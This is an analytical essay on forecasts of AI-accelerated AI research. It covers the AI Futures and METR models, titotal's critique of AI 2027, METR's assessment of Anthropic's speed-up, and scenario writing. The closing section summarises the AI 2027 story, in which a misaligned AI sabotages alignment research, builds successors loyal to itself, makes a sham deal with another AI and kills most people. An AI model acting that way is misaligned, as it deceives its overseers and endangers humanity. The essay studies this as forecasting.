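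METR (2026) applies the same kind of equation to research labour, which it splits into code and everything else, weighting each by its share of researchers' time. If researchers spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, four times as much code doubles research output, and a hundred times as much raises it tenfold.

Cotra then adds that ideas get harder to find. A common way to write this, named after the economist Charles Jones, is

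g_S = R / S^β

where S is software efficiency and β sets how quickly further gains become harder. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips roughly offset the rising difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a one-time boost to labour wears off. For example, suppose that software efficiency used to triple every year, that it now grows 2.5 times as fast, and that α and β are both ½. The initial labour requirement is 2.5², or about 6 times the old level. After four months it is about 11 times, and after a year about 32 times.

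Cotra's own estimate for Anthropic, after several months of faster progress, is around 10 times, with a wide margin of error. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but the match doesn't independently confirm the equation, because other plausible values of α would have given 5 or 50. The derivation does show that the gain in labour must be much larger than the gain in overall progress, and must keep growing to sustain that gain in progress.

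### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 combines these ingredients but treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Research taste is the judgement needed to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from results. METR's Thomas Kwa summarized the model's equations in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

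The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC). The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon an AC is assumed to have, then converts that horizon into an amount of effective compute. As effective compute approaches this level, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve to 100%. Coding tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the rest.

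Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company completes. The model combines them using a formula that differs slightly from Cobb-Douglas, in which unlimited coders with a fixed supply of chips bring only a limited speed-up. The maximum speed-up is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 times to 201 times.

During the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in the model. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and one in the top 0.1% has a taste of 3.7, so they get 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste is worse than its own. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, and much faster once everyone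 relies on AI's judgement. Average taste multiplied by the flow of experiments gives research effort, which replaces R in Jones's equation.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Better coding matters less and less because the company can run only a limited number of experiments. The speed of the feedback then depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^m, while the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate rises by a factor of 2^β. If m is larger than β, progress accelerates even without more chips. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

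Its strength depends on b, the time that one doubling of research speed takes relative to the doubling before. Doubling taste takes 1/m doublings of software efficiency, over which the growth rate of software changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m). Hence

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so b is about 1.2. Each doubling then takes 20% longer than the last, and the explosion fades unless the supply of chips grows. But the model draws its parameters at random from wide ranges, and b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations. In 17% it was below 0.7, which makes growth at least as explosive as in the model behind *AI 2027*.

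Simulations can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity because chip supply also grows in the model. The median simulation took five years to go from AC to superintelligence. Lifland considers this too slow, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The model gives a 43% chance of making that transition within three years, which Lifland raised to 60%.

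### Which parameters rest on data?

AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Many of the guesses are among the most influential values. The table shows some of Lifland's values from December 2025 and the basis for each.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recent doubling time of the 80% time horizon | About 5.5–6 months | METR's measurements, with judgement about which years count |
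| Difficulty of each doubling relative to the one before | 0.92 | Mostly argument and intuition |
| Time horizon of an AC | About 125 years of human work | Judgement |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | 2–201x (90% interval) | Estimates about a hypothetical company |
| Taste of a top researcher relative to the median | 3.7x | Judgement, with a survey of 12 people as a partial check |
| Improvement of AI's taste with effective compute | m of about 0.25 | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other tasks |

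Kwa thought a time horizon of 125 years, or even three years, was "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the bottleneck. A member of the AI Futures team agreed that 125 years was too long and had chosen a lower value. No one has timed people on tasks of either length, so measurements can't settle the question yet.

Research taste was the hardest of these parameters to estimate until October 2026, when *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it directly. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test could only propose experiments and interpret results. A second AI, the same for every participant, wrote the code and ran the experiments, using up to 40 hours of time on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and their best attempt at each task became the baseline.

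The score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

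That large change rests on only eight tasks and less than a year of fast growth. *TasteVal* gives participants a problem and doesn't test whether they can choose one worth solving, which is also part of taste in the forecasting model. The tasks have quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, and AI tends to do best under those conditions. The quality of the AI models' final results, ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The experiment still makes it hard to argue that AI's taste lags far behind its coding, at least on problems of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn call their own substitution naive, and the 88% is best read as a measure of how much the forecasting model depends on this one parameter.

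### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Kwa published an alternative for METR that has eight. It leaves out both research taste and the time horizon, and uses one quantity, f, for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

As before, S is software efficiency, L is human labour and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. C is compute, ζ is its weight, and f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. Dividing L by 1 − f applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does half the tasks in almost no time, people can concentrate on the other half and get through the work twice as fast. If it does 99%, they are 100 times as fast. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve, so better software automates more of the research that improves software.

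Kwa made three assumptions that slow progress. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, the remaining tasks can't be swapped for easier ones, and there is no built-in acceleration like that of the time horizon in the larger model. A fourth assumption speeds it up. Labour and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress, which Lifland finds implausible. Kwa replies that the assumption hardly affects the results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

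The median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032. By 2035, most simulations reach at least a thousandfold gain in software efficiency and 300 to 3,000 times today's research output. Much of the increase in output comes from chips. With α, the weight of labour, at 0.2, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies output only 2.5 times. Changing α hardly moves the date for the same reason. Faster-rising difficulty and slower automation delay it most, but even with β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the median is still 2034.

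The larger model is much less stable. Its AC date can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Going from half an hour, about where the 80% horizon stood in late 2025, to 125 working years takes 19 doublings. If all are equally hard, together they require 19 times as much growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) as the first alone. If each is 8% easier than the last, they require only 10 times as much. Growth in chip supply also slows around 2030 in the model, so any doublings still needed after that take longer. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the model's developers reported that the AC arrived in January 2040 when each doubling was only 1% easier than the last (a setting of 0.99), which is almost plain exponential growth.

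Kwa is right to criticize this sensitivity, and the AI Futures Project has since added other ways to set the AC's date. But 2032 isn't necessarily a more reliable answer. Kwa built the smaller model in about 15 hours from what METR calls "basically educated guesses", and no one can test it against the past because AI did little AI research before 2025. The two models also share assumptions about chips and software, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

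Cotra's case from November 2026 is hard to reconcile with Kwa's settings. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that α was at most 0.35. At α = 0.35, software gains 2 to 3 times as fast require 7 to 23 times the labour, which means AI would have to do 86–96% of the tasks. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, either automation has advanced far faster than in Kwa's model or labour matters more than Kwa assumed.

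### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

The AI Futures Model replaced an older model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The older model extrapolated growth in the time horizon to the level of a superhuman coder, then shortened the forecast time to account for AI speeding up research. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal criticised its assumptions, code and presentation. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and late that year published a detailed defence, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

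titotal's most important target was the growth curve. The model gave a 45% weight to a curve on which every doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, such a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. titotal considered this absurd and saw little reason to prefer this curve to the many others that rise faster than an exponential.

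The group conceded that its original arguments were underdeveloped and that one was wrong, but said it should have given accelerating curves more weight. It mainly argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. It replied to the objection about nanoseconds that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is.

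Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies the curve that the group used. Even if the horizon becomes infinite at some point, that doesn't determine when the acceleration begins or how sharp it is. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. A constant 10% matches neither figure. The code also treated the starting horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs, so it did not make the adjustment that the group recommends. titotal was right that the choice of curve was close to arbitrary, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that growth won't accelerate.

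Titotal criticised the choice of parameters, saying that the model was too elaborate for so few data points and that the forecasters had overridden the data they did have. A second version of the model supposedly began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had adjusted by judgement. AI Futures Project answered that its write-up had given the adjusted dates and the reasons for them. However, it agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, which it blamed on a lack of time, so titotal's objection on that point stands. It also defended complex models in general, arguing that forecasters would otherwise make the same adjustments in their heads, where nobody could inspect them. That is a good reason to publish guesses, but publishing them doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

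When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up between the present (1.1 times) and the superhuman coder (8.5 times). For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The code therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the intervening years, and fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later.

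With the correction, the accelerating curve also fits past time horizons much better, though the group admits that this was partly luck because it had not checked the fit before publication. The plain exponential fits the earliest models worse than before. As titotal argued, a simple test against past data would have caught the mistake.

The misdrawn graph was an error in presentation. *AI 2027* showed a curve rising through METR's data points toward a superhuman coder in March 2027, and members of the team later shared versions of it to suggest that new AI models were on the predicted path. But titotal discovered that the curve did not come from the forecasting model. The team confirmed this and then found a bug in the code, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier when it should have done so for each doubling of the horizon itself. The resulting curve was at the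 edge of the range that the model's simulations produced.

In its defence, the group noted that the graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical simulation did, so new results would have looked even better for the model if the group had plotted it correctly. This rebuts any suspicion that the group drew the graph to flatter its forecast. But readers who judged the model by how well the line fitted the data were not judging the model's typical output, and the group apologized for the error.

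The broadest disagreement was about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal showed that very different curves fit the same history and advised making plans that would work under almost any of them. The group agreed with both points but argued that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone who starts law school is implicitly assuming that AI won't transform the profession before the degree pays off. The group also argued that a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

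After the group addressed the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it had found itself, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of such a coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%, which is still a serious possibility.

While building the new model, AI Futures Project found another serious flaw in the old one. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, as though β in Jones's equation were zero. The group writes that it had not realized it was making this assumption. Running the model backwards would have done little to reveal this, because AI had barely sped up research in the years the data covered.

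## Why did leading forecasts move later in 2025 and earlier in 2026?

Since publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later once, at the end of 2025, and earlier three times, all in 2026.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | (first forecast) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Corrected model, slightly slow progress |
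| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added as inputs |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Only the forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026 concern the same milestone. (The group's own pages differ by a few months on Lifland's December figure, which its model's website gives as mid-2032.)

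### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo attributed his later date to "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general", according to *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed its own dates to *AI 2027*. The improved models probably mattered more than the slower progress. Correcting the old model's errors moved its median for a superhuman coder by more than two years. Lifland's median for that milestone was already 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown faults, but he still moved to 2032 for the somewhat easier AC milestone.

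In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters had switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizons continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of human work to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

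The new doubling time accounts for most of the change. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and reaching three working years from there takes 12.6 doublings. If all doublings take equally long, that is 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year removes only another six months. Both reductions are smaller in the group's model, where later doublings come faster, but the doubling time still has the larger effect. A change of a month and a half in the estimated doubling time, which is based on a handful of recent models, could therefore move the forecast by a year or more.

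Another of the group's reasons was that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The forecasters also gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies kept predicting that automated AI research would come even sooner than the group expected. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies believed an AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

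### Coding uplift and revenue

Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, so in August the group added two other ways to set its date. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (Subtracting one means that an AI that doesn't help at all counts as zero.) The time remaining is

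t = d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where d is the doubling time, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift that an AC would provide. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's medians as an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model gave Kokotajlo an earlier date, partly because the doubling time shrinks in it.

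This method needs a good estimate of today's uplift. The same formula would give May 2029 if the uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, and September 2027 if it were 4.

The revenue method extrapolates the relationship between AI capability and the leading company's annual revenue to the revenue that the forecasters would expect from a company with an AC. Revenue is easy to measure but reflects much besides capability, including prices and how much computing power a company can spare for customers. Industry totals are especially misleading because their growth can speed up even when no company's does. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total's growth would have sped up anyway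 as Anthropic's share increased. The AI Futures forecasters avoided part of this problem by using a single company's revenue and assuming that its growth would slow.

All three methods gave similar dates for an AC, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is modest support at best, because the same few people chose the inputs to every method and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. In August they also clarified that their dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift since April is due to the clarification.

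### How much does AI speed up researchers?

Experiments have found much smaller gains than surveys. In METR's randomized trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it actually slowed them down by about 20%. A later METR study found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR considers that estimate too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

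In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), the median estimates were that people worked 3 times as fast with AI but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense if AI leads people to do more low-value work. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs and that would once have taken a week.

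Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the survey's three measures of value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

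Anthropic's internal surveys show the steepest growth, from an uplift of 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, uplift minus one was doubling every two months. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used an earlier survey in its February risk report and found that the results were little evidence about risk, because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the figure of 4 for a different reason. It considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and says that if it were, powerful AI should be expected much sooner.

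If staff always report twice the true gain from AI, their uplift estimates are too high, though the gain (uplift minus one) still doubles at the rate they report. But if they have exaggerated more as AI improved and their enthusiasm grew, the reported trend is also too steep.

Output data help to check what people say. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July analysis for METR, Thomas Kwa put this figure into the equation that splits research labour into code and everything else. If the two parts have equal weight and AI helps only with coding, the research uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

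The result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to other work, so an eightfold increase in code means AI must have greatly sped up coding and freed a lot of time. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. Kwa found that the uplift stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions.

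The quality of the code matters more. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the true increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, though he noted that others at METR disagreed. His estimate is more credible than the self-reports because it starts from lines of code that Anthropic counted, but these are still a crude measure of research.

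### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring the pace of progress itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

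METR's main public evidence of faster progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast, though this estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR guesses that "perhaps 80 percent" of the current acceleration is due to AI. It thinks other causes played a larger part when progress first sped up in late 2025 than they do now.

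With models from all developers included, the acceleration is only 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, since scores for OpenAI's models had started rising faster in 2024.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models. The remaining points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time gain from a larger model. METR had already argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's fit also shows faster progress apart from the jump.

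The share due to AI is harder to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% would still be a judgement even if readers could see all of it.

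Anthropic's account lends the overall figure some support. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

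Evidence on uplift can't settle whether the estimate is right, because different formulas require very different gains in labour. Kwa's July analysis cites a formula in which the overall speed-up equals labour uplift to the power 0.55. Under that formula, doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. A speed-up of 1.7, roughly the part that METR attributes to AI, requires only 2.6, which is close to what Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code. Cotra estimated that a doubling would require an uplift of about 10, close to what staff reported informally. So both the low and the high uplift figures fit METR's result under some reasonable assumptions.

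### What the November forecast did with the result

The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. It put the speed-up due to AI alone at 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end. A speed-up of 1.7 would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

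The group kept its model and all its parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave later dates:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
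| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the extra uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes feedback, so progress keeps accelerating as AI takes over more research, whereas the straight-line extrapolation of taste assumes that progress continues at its present pace. The other reason is that filtering selects simulations in which AI already has good research taste. In the median run that passed the filter, AI's taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because a rise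 from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most runs the first filter kept.

Filtering is a standard way to update a simulation, but here it leaves few runs. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the new date comes from the extremes of parameter ranges that were mostly guesses. If the model failed because its equations were wrong, choosing different parameters wouldn't fix it. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

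Its final forecast was not simply the filtered result. All its authors now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

### Google DeepMind and the case for bottlenecks

Anthropic's experience may not be typical. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational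 investment.

The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report is stronger evidence about the pace because it includes measurements. Kavukcuoglu could still be right if AI was contributing a growing share of progress that would otherwise have slowed, or if the change was too recent to appear in the index.

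DeepMind's report is compatible with METR's finding, since one company can speed up while another doesn't. But the report is evidence against the assumption that heavy use of AI for coding soon produces faster progress everywhere. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is another reason to be cautious about that assumption.

In April 2025, FutureSearch had forecast that superhuman coders would arrive in 2032, later than the *AI 2027* team expected. It gave three reasons. Writing code is only part of research and development, so faster coding leaves researchers waiting for experiments. Companies also have commercial incentives to use staff and chips to serve customers, and governments can intervene and interrupt the work.

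During 2025 *AI 2027*'s forecast moved toward FutureSearch's date, then away from it. In April 2026 FutureSearch moved its own date only one year earlier, to 2031. It still considered the obstacles real but had begun to doubt that they would slow development much.

Events since then have weakened the argument without refuting it. The US government did intervene in February 2026, when the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use. A federal judge later blocked the designation. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed during the year in which the designation was made, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The argument about experiments remains the strongest of the three, because faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that AI can replace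 the people who decide what to test.

### Good updating or overreaction?

A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Kokotajlo had expected in April to adopt an earlier date in August, he should have adopted it in April. Three moves in the same direction during 2026 are weak evidence that the first two were too small, because even if each direction were equally likely, the second and third moves would both match the first a quarter of the time.

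Frequent revisions can also be consistent with good forecasting. If a well-calibrated forecaster initially gives an event probability p, the squared revisions through the day the outcome is known should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). Starting from 50%, that average is 0.25. A revision of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so a forecaster could make about six of them before exceeding the average. Four revisions in 19 months are too few to show overreaction by this test unless some of them were very large.

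Mowshowitz thinks some people reacted too late and some are now reacting too much. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, so METR's conclusion should not have been a shock. But he worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he puts the chance of SAR that year somewhat below 50%. These complaints are consistent, because someone who ignores a series of small signals may later overreact to one dramatic report.

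The more the forecasters trusted their old model, the less METR's report should have moved their forecast. If they fully accepted the model's 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7, the odds before the report were 4:96. If they also thought METR was four times as likely to report such a result when the speed-up was real as when it was not, the odds would rise to 16:96, a probability of only 14%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real. METR's wide range and the redactions make a ratio that high hard to justify from the report alone.

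The forecasters could reasonably decide instead that the 4% was a mistake. TasteVal's results in October had already suggested that the model underestimated AI's research taste, and the group cites several sources of evidence besides METR. But if the model was that wrong about November, its filtered date of February 2027 deserves little weight. The simpler extrapolations support a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, which is still much earlier than the group expected in August. They all assume that the recent pace will last, and several depend on data from Anthropic alone. If part of its acceleration was catching up or a one-time jump, those methods would give dates that are too early.

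## How is a scenario forecast written, and what does it claim?

Models of AI progress produce dates, but a date doesn't show what companies and governments would do as it approached, or whether their actions would bring it forward. A scenario forecast is meant to cover both, using a story in which each event has to follow from earlier ones.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

The strategist Herman Kahn developed the scenario method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wrote out how a nuclear war might start and spread, and looked for the points at which leaders could have acted differently. He borrowed the word "scenario" from film, where it meant the outline of a plot. Kahn used these stories as aids to thought and did not present them as predictions.

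The oil company Shell took up scenarios around 1970. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, thought single forecasts failed when managers most needed them, because the forecasts assumed that conditions would stay much the same. Wack's team separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood downstream is certain within days. The team then wrote several stories that shared the fixed elements and differed in the uncertain ones. Some included a steep rise in the price of oil, so Shell's managers had already thought about one when Arab producers cut output in October 1973.

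Wack wanted managers to check whether their plans would work in every scenario, not to pick the likeliest one. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, does the same for AI policy with five scenarios. CFG's staff drafted the scenarios and revised them after structured feedback sessions with outside experts. They also exchanged ideas informally with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

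A set like this is hard to prove wrong because, if the five futures differ enough, one of them will probably resemble what happens. A match is therefore weak evidence of foresight. But choosing the futures is also a kind of forecast. CFG considers futures without major disruption unlikely, and if it is wrong, a plan could work in all five and still waste money.

A single best-guess path covers far fewer possibilities than a set of scenarios, but readers can check it against events. The AI Futures Project chose this approach for *AI 2027* and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy".

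### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. During 2025 and 2026, its AI agents get better at coding and begin to speed up its research. In early 2027, when the agents are close to fully automating coding, China steals the trained model, leaving a Chinese rival only a few months behind. Over the following year, AI improves itself to superintelligence, and the US government becomes closely involved with the company. Staff see signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that it may be sabotaging research meant to correct this. An employee quits and leaks the warnings to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The AI designs successors loyal to itself, builds a robot economy, makes a sham deal with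 China's equally misaligned AI, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its short lead to switch to a safer design, which works. Power then passes to a group of technology magnates and government officials, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* puts at between ten and a hundred people.

### How the authors wrote it

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student, worked on the project part-time. In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo put the total effort at five people working full-time for more than half a year.

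The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, and then repeatedly asked "what would happen next" until it reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. It then scrapped the draft and started again, "many times" according to the foreword of AI Futures Project's printable version. When the story reached 2027, the team paused to run tabletop exercises and took ideas from them.

Writing a scenario's events in order makes authors think about consequences they would otherwise skip. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulled ahead. When he had to decide what its rivals would do next, he realized for the first time that they would have a commercial reason to call for safety regulation.

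Some of the details were little more than guesses. In an early draft, California passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. After the bill failed, the authors assumed that there would be no meaningful regulation. They avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it. For the 2028 election, they asked policy specialists in Washington, found that none of them knew who would win, and chose Vice President JD Vance as the winner.

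Choosing the most likely event at each step also leaves a scenario with too few dramatic events overall, as Lifland pointed out. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the most likely version of each month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still contains too few surprises, though adding more would have given critics more improbable events to attack.

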